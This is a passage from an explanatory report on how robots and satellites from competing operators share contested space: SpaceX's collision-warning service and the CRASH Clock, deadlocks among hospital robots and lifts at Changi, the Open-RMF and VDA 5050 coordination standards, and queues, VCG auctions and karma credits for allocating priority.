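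SpaceX counted about 164,000 approaches in six months that came less than four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre, though not all of them were dangerous. Starlink satellites met roughly 650 manoeuvring satellites from other operators in 2026, and operators shared trajectories for only about half of them. According to SpaceX, some operators withhold trajectories to protect commercial information, and others can't get their government's permission to share them. Those that do share sometimes send poor data. The July filing mentions predicted paths that would have taken a satellite in a stable orbit below the atmosphere's edge and back to Earth. It also mentions error estimates that were far too small, which can make the formula above give a negligible probability when the danger is real.

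### Depending on the largest operator

SpaceX offers free Stargaze warnings to operators that submit their own trajectories, which gives them a good reason to do so. Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* promises results in less than a minute. No other operator could easily match the tracking, because it relies on a fleet of more than 11,000 satellites as of October 2026. SpaceX also has a stronger interest than anyone in keeping these orbits usable.

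SpaceX would track the traffic, calculate the risks and make most of the manoeuvres, but it also competes with the companies that would depend on it. They would have to send SpaceX their plans and accept its estimate of when their satellites were in danger. SpaceX could change the terms or withdraw the service. NASA's part in the system has also shrunk. The original plan for Starling 1.5 placed the ground service at NASA's Ames Research Center, but NASA's later account describes a service that SpaceX implemented and the experiment helped to validate.

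A technical failure at SpaceX could have worse effects than a commercial dispute. It might cut off collision warnings and, at the same time, stop Starlink satellites from making their usual avoidance manoeuvres. Other operators, who have hardly ever had to avoid a Starlink, would then have to do so without their usual data. A fault like the 2019 paging failure, which affected one encounter, could now affect thousands.

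The United States is building a public alternative, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which provides free basic tracking data and warnings. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* gave January 2026 as its planned full release date. Operators can reduce their dependence on SpaceX by sending the same trajectories to both systems. For now, using SpaceX's service seems safer than refusing it, because waiting up to eight hours for a comparison is a known weakness, while the harm from dependence is still hypothetical. However, almost all the evidence that Stargaze works comes from SpaceX.

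### How long the satellites could go without manoeuvring

Thiele and colleagues estimate the expected time until two tracked objects would come close enough to collide if all satellites stopped manoeuvring and controlling their orientation. They call this measure the CRASH Clock.

The calculation treats objects like molecules in a gas. The researchers divide low orbit into shells 1 kilometre thick, count the objects in each, and assume that they move in random directions. Two objects then meet at about 10 kilometres per second on average. The paper's simplest example is the densest Starlink region, a layer 30 kilometres thick at an altitude of about 550 kilometres. It holds roughly 3,600 satellites, or two for every 10 million cubic kilometres. If an approach within 10 metres counts as a possible collision, one occurs there about every 11 days.

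The clock value comes from adding up all the shells. It counts approaches within 10 metres between satellites or rocket bodies, within 5 metres between one of these and debris, and within 10 centimetres between two pieces of debris. The dates below come from the paper and the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, and the last column is calculated from the clock value.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
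|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The trend is more reliable than any single value. An approach within 10 metres doesn't always end in a collision, although the largest Starlinks are about 30 metres across. With distance limits of 4.8 metres for satellites and 2.4 metres for debris, the June 2025 value rises from 5.5 to 23 days, and the 2018 value rises to 701 days.

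Another objection is that operators arrange the satellites of one fleet to miss each other, so the satellites would need time to drift out of formation before the random model applied. Thiele and colleagues tested this with a simulation that started from the real orbits. Approaches within 100 metres occurred every 42 minutes, compared with every 60 minutes in the random model. That supports the model at 100 metres, but the clock depends on approaches within 10 metres, which were too rare to test this way.

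The researchers stress that the clock measures how much time operators would have to recover from a software failure or a severe solar storm. It doesn't predict a runaway chain of collisions, which would take decades or centuries to develop. In May 2024, a storm heated and expanded the upper atmosphere, and nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days to make up for the extra drag. During such a storm, predicted positions can be wrong by several kilometres. With an uncertainty of 3 kilometres, the formula gives even a predicted direct hit a probability of 1 in 180,000. An operator whose threshold is 1 in 10,000 would then receive no alarms, while SpaceX's threshold would require a manoeuvre at every predicted pass within about 7 kilometres.

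## Robots from several manufacturers in one hospital or warehouse

A hospital owns its corridors and lifts and can decide which robots may use them, but it usually doesn't write the robots' software. Each manufacturer supplies a fleet manager, a program that gives its robots their tasks and routes, so robots from two manufacturers may share a corridor without a common system to coordinate them.

Changi General Hospital in Singapore had about 50 robots from eight manufacturers when Knight (2021) described it for *WIRED*. Two delivery robots would freeze in a hallway or outside a lift, each waiting for the other to move. Selina Seah, who directs the hospital's robotics centre, said this used to happen "several times a day", and that people had to pull the robots apart.

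### A lift for each make

MfgRobots' *Enhancing AMR Coordination Across Multiple Vendors* quotes Brian Gerkey, chief executive of Open Robotics, a nonprofit that maintained widely used robot software. One of his customers, a hospital in Singapore, used robots from three companies and wanted to add a fourth kind, but had no free lifts. Robots of different makes couldn't share a lift because each would wait for the others to get out first when the doors opened.

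Changi General Hospital has described the same problem as the unnamed hospital in Gerkey's account. *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other* (Wong, 2022) reports that Changi had to build dedicated lifts when it started using robots in 2015. Its chief executive, Ng Wai Hoe, said that it could not keep doing this for every brand. The hospital's slides, *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* (2021), list lifts and routes assigned to a single fleet among its difficulties. Without a dedicated lift, a person had to help the robot change floors, according to the hospital's *Robot lift integration challenge*.

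### Four conditions for deadlock

In 1971 the computer scientists Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani listed four conditions that must all hold for programs to deadlock. The same conditions apply to robots at a lift. Suppose robot A arrives in a lift that holds one robot. Robot A needs to drive out onto the spot in front of the doors, where robot B is waiting to get in.

| Condition | At the lift | A remedy that removes it |
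|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | The lift and the spot outside each hold one robot | Install a lift with room for both |
| Holding while waiting | A keeps the lift while it waits for the spot, and B keeps the spot while it waits for the lift | Reserve the lift and the spot for A before it sets off |
| No forced release | Nothing can make either robot give up its place | Let a controller order B to back away |
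| A circle of waiting | A waits for B, and B waits for A | Make B queue to one side, where A doesn't need to go |

Removing any one condition is enough to prevent or end the deadlock. At Changi, people forced the release by pulling the robots apart. Giving each manufacturer's robots their own lift prevents the circular wait, because neither group ever waits for a place that the other holds. But this wastes capacity, since one manufacturer's lift may stand idle while another's robots queue.

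The problem is simpler when, as in Gerkey's example, the robots all wait for the others to get out. The doorway is free, so this is the symmetric stall described in the section on collision avoidance, and any tie-break would end it. Two self-driving wheelchairs stalled this way at Singapore's Changi Airport in April 2026. Both played the message "Excuse me, please step aside" until one turned away, according to Stomp's *AI wheelchairs' polite 'stand-off' at Changi Airport goes viral*.

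Changi General Hospital manages robots' use of its lifts with RoMi-H, software that passes messages between the robots, lifts and doors. The hospital's requirements for suppliers, *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)*, set out how robots share a lift with people. The robot stops at a waiting point and reports its position. RoMi-H switches the lift from passenger to robot service, calls it, and signals the robot to enter once the doors are open. It returns the lift to passenger service only after the robot reports that it has left.

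The procedure reserves the lift for one robot, but none of its 18 steps reserves the space outside the doors on the destination floor. The hospital therefore has to place waiting points away from those doors or rely on RoMi-H's traffic planning to keep the space clear.

### How Open-RMF finds a conflict

RoMi-H uses Open-RMF, a free framework for coordinating robots from different manufacturers. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) cites a 2007 result that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing some information about the overall situation. Open-RMF collects that information in a traffic schedule, a central database of where every robot intends to be and when.

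Each fleet connects through an adapter, a program that translates between the manufacturer's fleet manager and the shared system. The adapter reports its robots' planned movements to the schedule, and when it plans a new route, it can search for one that avoids the movements already scheduled. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview*, part of the framework's documentation, describes avoiding conflicts this way as the best case, because the fleets don't need to negotiate.

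The fleets don't need to share a map of permitted routes. A developer explains in *Do all fleet adapters share the same graph?* (Achllle, 2021) that the schedule compares trajectories, stored as short curves through space and time. The system can therefore calculate how close two robots will come even if they follow entirely different route networks, or none.

Delays and unexpected obstacles can later cause robots' plans to conflict. According to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each robot has a footprint, which approximates its body, and a larger vicinity that others must keep out of. A conflict exists when one robot's footprint is due to enter another's vicinity.

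Suppose robot A has a footprint with a radius of 0.3 metres and a vicinity with a radius of 0.5 metres, while B's are 0.5 and 0.9 metres. A's footprint reaches B's vicinity when their centres are 1.2 metres apart, and B's footprint reaches A's vicinity at 1 metre, so the schedule reports a conflict below 1.2 metres. The robot with the more cautious setting determines the distance, so a manufacturer that sets a very large vicinity makes every other fleet go around its robots.

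### Proposals, replies and a judge

When the schedule detects a conflict, it notifies the fleets involved, which then negotiate. Each fleet proposes its preferred route, then responds to the other's proposal with a route that its own robot can follow without conflicting with the proposed one. A separate program, the judge, compares the resulting combinations of routes, chooses one and notifies the fleets.

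Suppose a robot carrying medicine and a robot carrying linen are due to meet in a narrow corridor. The linen robot would lose 20 seconds by waiting, and the medicine robot would lose 12 seconds by taking another corridor.

| Plan | Medicine robot's delay | Linen robot's delay | Total | Total if the medicine robot's delay counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine robot keeps its route | 0 s | 20 s | 20 | 20 |
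| Linen robot keeps its route | 12 s | 0 s | 12 | 36 |

OSRF says its standard judge treats all robots equally and picks the lowest total delay, so the medicine robot would take the detour. In Changi's slides, the judge can weight each delay by the importance of the task. With a weight of three, the medicine robot would keep its route.

A fleet that can't accommodate a proposal rejects it and sends back a set of routes, usually between 10 and 200, that its robot could follow. The other fleet must then find a new proposal compatible with at least one of those routes. This narrows the search without either manufacturer revealing how its planner works.

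The work of coordinating robots grows quickly with their number. Two robots can accommodate each other in two orders, three in six, and five in 120.

The judge also relies on the delays that follow from each fleet's proposals. In the example, if the medicine robot's adapter offered only a detour that took 25 extra seconds, the judge would let the robot keep its route even without any weighting. A manufacturer could therefore gain by offering only slow detours, much as an arm in the earlier laboratory experiment could gain by misreporting its distance. A hospital has some protection because its suppliers must report each robot's position once a second, and it could use those records to check whether one make's robots always seem to have unusually long detours.

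### When the robots keep moving

A fleet can also forfeit, meaning its planner gives up because it can't find a workable route quickly enough. Another combination usually succeeds. If none does, the robots may actually deadlock, but OSRF considered a solution then "practically assured", because the robots would have stopped and their movement would no longer disrupt the calculation.

In *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns*, a user who posts as alex-roba objected that robots keep following their conflicting plans after a forfeit and could collide before they stop. The user wanted Open-RMF to stop every robot in the conflict until the negotiation succeeded.

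A maintainer who posts as mxgrey replied in February 2025 that this behaviour was deliberate. Robot manufacturers had feared that Open-RMF would diminish their products, so the developers designed it to support a robot's own navigation rather than strictly control it. They expected some robots to get past each other using built-in obstacle avoidance, which a forced stop would have prevented. They also worried that one stopped robot would delay many others. Manufacturers generally assured them that the robots would keep a safe distance, so the worst outcome should have been two stationary robots that could negotiate again.

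The developers changed their minds with experience. Letting the robots continue caused more delay than it prevented, and negotiations were hardest when robots were already face to face, which contradicts the documentation's optimism about deadlocks. According to mxgrey, many robots have blind spots or react late to moving obstacles, and their emergency stops often leave so little margin that dangerous collisions can still occur. Robots resolve conflicts by themselves only where they have plenty of room.

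Requiring robots to stop when they meet would reduce the risk of collision, but it would work best if they stopped early. If they stop 10 metres apart, there may still be a side corridor between them that one can use to let the other pass. If they stop only when they are almost touching, one may have to reverse the whole way. The rule also needs an exception for places such as lifts and fire doors, where a stationary robot creates a new danger.

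The developers no longer stand by the original assumptions, but say removing them would require rewriting the negotiation system. In the new design, a change to any robot's plan will need consent from all the other robots. That should prevent robots from following plans known to be incompatible, but one unresponsive adapter could hold up every fleet unless the rules include a time limit.

In the meantime, building managers can mark troublesome areas as mutex groups, which admit one robot at a time and switch off negotiation there. A group covering both the lift and the spot outside it would prevent a robot from holding one while waiting for the other, because it would get both or neither. The drawback is lost capacity, since a second robot in a long corridor has to wait even if it is going the same way as the first.

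### One controller for every make

Under the VDA 5050 standard, one program, called fleet control, commands all the robots, so fleets don't have to negotiate with each other. The German car industry association VDA and the machinery association VDMA developed the standard for factories and warehouses. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), version 3.0 of the standard, defines the messages between fleet control and robots of any make.

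Fleet control sends each robot an order made up of points and the paths between them. The robot may drive only as far as the last released point. It reports its state at least every 30 seconds and whenever something important changes. If it loses its connection, it still drives to the last released point, so fleet control has to keep the route to that point clear.

The standard requires fleet control to detect and resolve deadlocks but doesn't specify how, so two suppliers can follow it and still differ greatly in how well their robots share a corridor. The standard also doesn't define how two fleet controls should coordinate. If two companies in a warehouse each insist on using their own fleet control, a common message format for the robots won't determine which company's robot goes first.

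Version 3.0 adds zones for robots that plan their own routes. Before entering a "release" zone, a robot must request access and wait until fleet control grants it. If several release zones overlap, the robot needs approval for all of them before it enters the shared area. It may also request a zone on another floor's map. Robot A could therefore get access to the spot outside the third-floor lift before entering the lift on the first floor, although fleet control's programmers would have to enforce that sequence themselves.

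Fleet control can also revoke access or let it expire. Depending on the zone's settings, a robot already inside then stops, continues or leaves. Only the last setting forces the robot to give up the zone, and it works only if the robot has somewhere to go. Fleet control must treat the zone as occupied until the robot confirms the revocation, so that a lost message doesn't result in a second robot entering too early.

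At a test event in Dortmund in April 2024, eight robots from different manufacturers drove around a 500-square-metre field using an earlier version of the interface, according to Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems*. The test showed that robots of several makes can take orders through the same interface, but they had more than 60 square metres each on average, which is much easier than sharing a busy hospital lift. In VDA's (2026) release announcement for version 3.0, Andreas Scherb of VDMA said he was keen to see how the new version would prove itself in retail and industry.

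### Robots that report but take no orders

The standard from MassRobotics, a nonprofit robotics centre in Boston, requires less of manufacturers. A robot sends a setup message about itself, then status messages that include its future destination, according to Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots*. Any company has been able to adopt the standard since May 2021, but Choi, of the navigation company BlueBotics, notes that compliance is not mandatory.

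These messages let a warehouse manager see every make of robot on one dashboard, the use Oitzman describes. The first public demonstration took place at a FedEx laboratory in October 2021. The messages also help with differences between the maps that the robots build. These maps can look quite different because a sensor a foot above the floor detects table legs where one at four feet finds open space. The standard refers to a common coordinate framework, which lets software place all the robots on one map.

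But the standard doesn't give anyone authority to tell a robot to wait. Under the SAE scheme for cars described earlier, it would count as status-sharing with a little intent-sharing, whereas Open-RMF is used to negotiate agreement and VDA 5050 to send orders. If two robots report that they are heading for the same lift, each fleet manager may leave it to the other to respond.

A newer proposal would have robots share more about their intentions. Andrew Singletary of the robot-safety company 3Laws and Daniel Theobald, who created the MassRobotics standard, lead the working group. TechNewsWorld's *Robotics Framework Aims to Prevent Conflicts in Shared Spaces* gives the example of a robot that needs to pass a machine working in a pharmaceutical plant. The machine replies either that it will clear the space soon or that it will stay, in which case the robot takes another route.

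The proposal's five core data points are location, speed, direction, health and availability for tasks. None of them describes a planned route, so the system depends on a separate vocabulary for what a robot is trying to do, which the group is still defining. Singletary says manufacturers won't have to reveal their control software. The framework is voluntary and doesn't replace fleet managers. If two robots both reply that they need the same space, something else has to decide between them.

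### Traffic rules for any planner

If all robots follow strict rules of movement, it might be unnecessary to know how another company's robots plan. In *Ensuring Progress for Multiple Mobile Robots via Space Partitioning, Motion Rules*, Liang, Thomason and colleagues (2021) propose a set of such rules, which they call a motion pact. They prove that if all the robots obey the pact, every robot can reach its destination, whatever software chooses its routes.

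The pact divides the floor into three kinds of region. A one-way lane, called a flow region, runs along every wall and around every obstacle. Small passage regions connect these lanes and guard the ends of stretches too narrow for two robots. The remaining floor is open, and robots may cross it in any direction.

To claim a place, a robot sends a request to an arbiter, which can be a central program or a set of messages between the robots. The request specifies the place and the length of the stay. Older requests have priority. Each robot can have only one request of its own at a time, and while it waits, it may move only if another robot forces it to. It therefore can't reserve a large part of the building in advance, the way an operator could in the drone example.

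If a robot's path is blocked by another robot with a newer request, the second robot must move. It goes to a free spot within 90 degrees of the direction in which the first is pushing. If a third robot blocks that spot, the second pushes it, using the first robot's priority. The robots don't have to touch, because the calculation can include a safety margin around each one.

The proof starts with the robot that has the oldest request. A limit on the number of robots guarantees that some spots are always free, and the pushing spreads until it reaches one, so this robot gets to its spot in a finite time. The next request then becomes the oldest, and the same argument applies until every robot has reached its spot.

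The number of robots allowed on the floor is at most the number that could physically fit minus the number of regions. A floor with 12 regions and room for 100 robots may therefore hold at most 88. One-way lanes alone would not prevent deadlock, because each robot in a full loop waits for the one ahead. The free spots and the requirement to move when pushed get the loop moving again. *OpenRing* (2026) also aims for deadlock-free traffic under any planner on floors with one-way lanes.

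The pact's assumptions exclude many real fleets. Liang and colleagues assume that all robots are discs of the same size, can move in any direction, can change speed instantly and already have software that prevents collisions. But a hospital's bed mover and medicine cart differ in size, and a typical forklift can't move sideways. The researchers tested the pact only in a proof-of-concept simulation with several floor plans, and they report no travel times or success rates.

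The proof also puts no upper limit on the wait. A robot could ask to stay at a popular spot for an hour, and the guarantee would still hold as long as the others got their turn in a finite time. Manufacturers can use any planner, but they must let the pact override it whenever another robot pushes.

### What a building owner can require

A hospital can refuse to admit robots that won't cooperate. Changi's requirements sort them by how much information and control the manufacturer gives RoMi-H.

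| Level | What RoMi-H can do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High | See positions and destinations, pause robots, and change their routes | Meets the requirement |
| Medium | See positions and destinations, and pause robots | Minimum for new robots |
| Low | See positions and destinations | Staff must keep the fleet apart from others by place or time |
| None | Nothing | Other robots treat these as obstacles, and staff must keep them apart |

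According to Open-RMF's documentation, a shared space can have at most one fleet that reports its position but takes no instructions. Other fleets can plan around it, but if robots from two such fleets meet, the system can't make either give way. OSRF warns that deadlocks would then be nearly impossible to avoid.

Changi also requires simulations before robots start work, including simulations of traffic conflicts in a crowded hallway. During a fire, RoMi-H must be able to send the robots to set places, and a robot in a lift must get out. Austin can't require robotaxis to pass a test with competitors' cars before they enter its streets, because Texas bars cities from regulating them. Even a state that wanted such a test would have to design it for an open road network, while a hospital can test the robots it has bought in its own corridors.

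Werner Kraus of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute told Knight that customers had forced some robot makers to open their software. Customers still have to pay to fit the robots into their buildings and systems, which Bob Bollinger of Procter & Gamble said cost his company more than the robots themselves, according to MfgRobots.

Evidence that these terms work at Changi is encouraging but limited. Seah spoke of the daily stand-offs in the past tense, and the hospital planned to begin introducing RoMi-H in most of its robots and infrastructure by the end of 2022. iTnews Asia's *Partnership integrating robots with smart building infrastructure* reports successful trials in public hospitals and Covid-19 facilities. None of these accounts includes the number of stand-offs after the change or how long robots wait for lifts, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from negotiation rather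 than simpler measures, such as better waiting points.

The hospital also has an advantage over a city because delays to any of the robots affect its own work. It therefore makes sense for the hospital to add their delays together, and it can decide that medicine matters more than linen. A warehouse owner who rents space to two competing companies can set terms of entry as the hospital does, but each tenant is affected only by delays to its own robots. Neither tenant has a reason to wait longer so that the other can save even more time, unless the owner ranks their deliveries or lets them pay for priority.

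## Queues, auctions and credits for contested space

A warehouse owner can let two competing tenants pay for priority, but each tenant alone knows how much a minute's wait costs it, and each may gain by exaggerating that cost. Serving robots in the order they request access is the simplest rule, and it avoids this problem.

### Reserving a path through a crossing

*Multiagent Traffic Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2004) proposed a reservation system for self-driving cars at road crossings. A computer at the crossing, called the intersection manager, divides the area into a grid of tiles. An approaching car sends a request with its arrival time, speed, direction, size and acceleration limits. The manager simulates the car's path and records which tiles it would cover at each moment, with a small time margin before and after. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same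 moment, the manager rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. Otherwise, the manager reserves the tiles for the car. No car may enter without a reservation, so a car can't get through first by refusing to yield.

In a simulation with one lane in each direction, reservations delayed cars by 0.016 seconds on average and 0.9 seconds at worst. A traffic light with a 20-second cycle delayed them by 5.8 seconds on average and 15.5 seconds at worst. The test conditions favored reservations, since only about 12 cars a minute arrived and none of them turned. Traffic lights waste a lot of time on quiet roads. A light that is green for half of a 20-second cycle delays a lone car by 2.5 seconds on average, even ignoring the time lost in braking.

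Reservations also did well in heavier traffic. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) added turns and simulated three lanes in each direction, with up to roughly 150 cars a minute. The average delay rose only to about 0.35 seconds.

Early versions could get stuck when cars further back in a lane reserved tiles that the first car needed. The first car couldn't get a reservation, and the cars behind couldn't use theirs until it moved. After rejecting a car's request, the 2008 version therefore rejects requests from cars behind it in the lane until that car or one ahead of it gets a reservation.

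The 2008 system can also give priority to emergency vehicles, which identify themselves in their requests. Dresner and Stone suggest a secret key to stop ordinary cars from claiming the same status. Such a key can't show that a delivery robot is in a hurry, because it only proves what kind of vehicle is asking, such as an ambulance. Ordinary vehicles get priority in the order of their requests, as drones do under first-filed priority. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) lists this policy's need for very little information as an advantage. As over Dallas, though, the policy ignores how urgent each trip is.

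If operators can claim urgency for free, each does best to report the highest urgency for every trip, so the manager can't learn which trips are urgent by asking.

### Paying for the delay you cause

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment makes it expensive for parties to exaggerate their waiting costs. Each party states its waiting cost, the manager chooses the order with the lowest total cost, and each party pays for the delay it imposes on the others.

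Suppose robots A, B and C arrive together at a passage that takes each of them one minute to cross. Waiting costs them $5, $3 and $1 a minute. The cheapest order is A, B, C.

| Robot | Waiting time | Waiting cost | Payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 min | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| B | 1 min | $3 | $1 | $4 |
| C | 2 min | $2 | $0 | $2 |

A pays $4 because it delays B and C by a minute each, which costs B $3 and C $1. B delays only C, so it pays $1. C pays nothing because it delays nobody.

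If B claims $6 a minute to go first, it no longer waits, but it delays A and C and pays $6, so its total cost rises from $4 to $6. Claiming too little doesn't help either. If B claims 50 cents, it goes last, pays nothing and loses $6 by waiting two minutes. Moving up one place saves a robot its own cost for a minute but adds the overtaken robot's cost to its payment. This is worthwhile only if its own cost is higher, in which case an honest claim would already have put it ahead.

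The order is efficient, but the operators may still dislike the scheme. If the manager had drawn lots, each robot would have waited one minute on average, at a total cost of $9. With VCG payments, waiting costs only $5, but the operators also pay the manager $5, so they lose $10 in all. They are better off only if the manager returns some of the money or spends it on something they need.

Returning the money can bring back the incentive to lie. If the manager splits the $5 equally, B can claim $4.90 and still go second. A's payment rises from $4 to $5.90, and B gets a third of the extra $1.90. A rebate that doesn't depend on the day's claims, such as a fixed annual sum, would avoid this.

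Real vehicles also keep arriving while others wait. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) handles this by letting the vehicle at the front of each lane bid, with payments designed so that truthful bidding remains the best strategy as traffic changes. An earlier auction by Schepperle and Böhm, which *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) reviews, used a simpler second-price rule, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. This auction achieved a lower average travel time than first come, first served when travel times were weighted by the value of each vehicle's time.

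### When honesty stops paying

The VCG argument assumes that each robot bids to minimize only its own costs, which is rarely true of a fleet. Suppose one operator owns A and B. If it claims $1.10 for B instead of $3, the order stays the same, but A's payment falls from $4 to $2.10, saving the operator $1.90. The manager could prevent this by treating the two robots as one bidder and charging the operator $2 for making C wait two minutes, but would have to know who owns each robot.

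Separate owners can use the same trick. B loses nothing by claiming $1.10, because it still crosses second and pays $1. A's operator could secretly share its $1.90 saving with B's operator.

Repeated encounters make such deals easier to enforce, but also make threats possible. B can claim $4.90, which raises A's payment to $5.90 and costs B nothing. B has no reason to do this in a single encounter, but if the two meet every morning, B's operator could keep doing it until A's operator agreed to let B go first sometimes.

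An operator can avoid the payment entirely by using false identities. Suppose operators X and Y each need both halves of a corridor in the same minute, which is worth $10 to X and $6 to Y, so X should win. But Y registers under two names and claims under each that a different half is worth $10. The claims total $20, so both names win. If the manager removes either name from the calculation, the best remaining use of the corridor is worth $10, which is what the other name already gets. Neither name appears to reduce what the others get, so Y pays nothing.

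### The rich go first

Even if everyone is honest, payments measure what people are willing to spend, which depends on how much they have. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, make this objection to surge pricing in ride-hailing, which in practice gives trips to those who can afford them. Issuing everyone tradable road credits doesn't solve the problem, because wealthy people can buy more.

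The objection seems weaker between two delivery companies than between two commuters, since a company's loss from delay is financial. But a company spending investors' money to win customers could outbid a smaller competitor at every doorway, even when its deliveries were less urgent. The smaller company's robots would then arrive late, and it might lose customers and, with them, the money it needed to bid for priority.

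### Credits earned by yielding

In karma schemes, parties bid with credits instead of money. They earn credits by giving way and can't buy them. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019) proposed such schemes for vehicles at crossings. Suppose two cars have 9 credits each, and one bids 6 while the other bids 2. The higher bidder goes first and gives up the 6 credits it bid. In one version, those credits go to the other car, leaving the two with 3 and 15. In another, all credits given up go into a pot that the system shares among everyone. A car that isn't in a hurry has a reason to bid low and save its credits for a day when it is.

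Elokda and colleagues simulated 200 agents that met in random pairs, with 1,000 encounters each. A delay usually counted as 1 unit of harm to an agent and occasionally as 10, and only the agent knew which. When agents gave enough weight to the future, the results were nearly as efficient as those of an all-knowing dispatcher that always favoured the more urgent agent, and they were much fairer. Agents that ignored the future bid all their credits each time. If the winner paid the loser directly, one agent at a time ended up with all the credits, and the order among the rest was essentially random.

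The simulations also included a tenth of agents who were urgent half the time, while the rest were urgent a tenth of the time. The all-knowing dispatcher let the more often urgent agents go first in 68% of their encounters, but under karma they went first in only about 44%. Karma therefore gives no advantage to an operator that treats every trip as urgent. But it would also give none to a company that carries urgent medical supplies all day, unless the scheme's designers gave that company extra credits.

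*Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a simulation of shared car chargers. Average waits under karma were shorter than under first come, first served, but longer than under a rule that served the earliest deadline first and assumed drivers reported their deadlines honestly. Karma gave the highest average payoff because the most urgent users waited much less.

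*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people recruited online used karma to bid in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In one version a win was worth 5 points half the time and 1 point otherwise. In the other it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time.

About 90% of participants did better than they would have with random allocation. The median gain was 11% in the first half of the game and 12% in the second. Always giving the resource to the more urgent player would have gained about 33% in the first version and 50% in the second, so the participants missed most of the possible benefit. Their main mistake was bidding too much when they had little to gain, which a robot's software could avoid. However, each participant had one account and met anonymous opponents,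 whereas a fleet operator might have thousands of accounts and recognise its competitors' robots on sight.

### Starting balances, newcomers and hoarders

It is difficult to decide who should start with credits when companies run fleets. If every new robot receives 9 credits, a company that registers 100 robots has 900 before it has given way to anyone. Once a robot has spent its credits, the company could also re-register it as new. If newcomers start with nothing, they have to yield until they have earned enough credits to compete, which protects established companies. Giving each company one account would stop the false registrations, but the designers would still have to decide how many more credits a fleet of 1,000 should get than a fleet of 10.

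If an operator can pool its robots' credits, it could send cheap, empty robots to busy crossings just to give way, then use the credits they earn for its loaded robots. This would add traffic at the crossings where the scheme is supposed to reduce waiting.

The total supply of credits matters too. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) studies systems in which agents earn an artificial currency by doing things for one another. More currency helps up to a threshold, beyond which it is worth so little that nobody will do anything to earn it, and the system crashes. Bidding should make karma less sensitive to this, since prices can rise with the supply. According to an earlier version of the paper (2007), hoarders act like a cut in the money supply, and ordinary agents suffer as the number of hoarders grows.

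Hoarding can be unintentional. In the 2022 simulations, patient agents bid slightly less than impatient ones, built up far more credits over time and went first somewhat more often. A small tax of 0.005 times the square of each agent's balance, shared out equally, corrected this. An agent with 10 credits paid 0.5 and one with 20 paid 2. But a tax also penalises an operator that is saving for a real emergency.

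### Bidding for a smaller share of the swerve

Two robots on a collision course can also bid over how much each has to turn. *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) combines an auction with a safety controller. The controller checks whether the robots' preferred movements would keep them far enough apart. If not, it calculates the total correction needed, and the robots bid for "avoidance credits", shares of the right of way that add up to 1. Unlike karma, these credits can't be saved for later.

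A robot with credit cᵢ must make the correction

Δᵢ = (1 − cᵢ)S / Σ(1 − cⱼ),

where the sum covers all the robots involved. With two robots, one that wins 70% of the credit makes 30% of the correction. The corrections always add up to S, whatever the robots bid. This solves the problem of mismatched shares in ORCA, where two companies could each set their robots to do less than half of the avoiding.

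Each bid consists of a price and a maximum quantity of credit. The robots take turns revising their bids until none can do better, and each then pays a VCG price. Under the paper's assumptions, truthful bidding is optimal and leads to the division of effort with the highest total value to the robots. Each robot has to disclose only its price at the quantity it requests, not everything it knows about its costs. The auction runs when a danger first appears or the group of robots involved changes.

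Corbin and colleagues tested the method on four small robots that could steer but drove at a constant 10 centimetres per second. Robot 1 met the other three in turn. The researchers programmed each robot to value credit eight times as much after every encounter, so Robot 1 won 50% of the credit in its first encounter, 71% in the second and 92% in the third. The table compares Robot 1's steering under this method and under a standard controller that minimises the group's total correction at each moment.

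| Steering correction (radians) | Standard controller | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 5.20 | 3.40 |
| Robot 2 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| Robot 3 | 1.71 | 2.15 |
| Robot 4 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| All four | 10.70 | 10.66 |

The robots kept their minimum distance of 12 centimetres with both controllers. The auction cut Robot 1's turning by about a third without increasing the total, although Robot 4 then turned slightly more than Robot 1. The test doesn't show whether competing companies would bid honestly, because the researchers wrote all the valuations.

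The safety guarantee also depends on each robot making its assigned correction. The method doesn't yet check that a robot can turn that sharply, and a company that won little credit could ignore the result. The robots bid before they know how much total turning an encounter will require. For long-term fairness, Corbin and colleagues suggest adding karma or an outside regulator.

### What operators use today

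No auction or karma scheme is known to govern competing operators' robots in daily use. The drones over Dallas come closest to Dresner and Stone's system because their operators reserve space in advance, but the operators don't bid or pay for priority. Dresner and Stone mention an earlier laboratory system that ran on real autonomous vehicles but did not involve rival companies. It worked much like theirs would if the whole crossing were a single tile.

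The best real example of karma comes from food banks in the United States, which bid "shares" for donated food. At the end of each day, the system redistributes the shares they spent. According to Elokda and colleagues, this increased participation and helped donations move more freely. The food banks have a reason to save shares because they deal with one another daily, with no planned end date.

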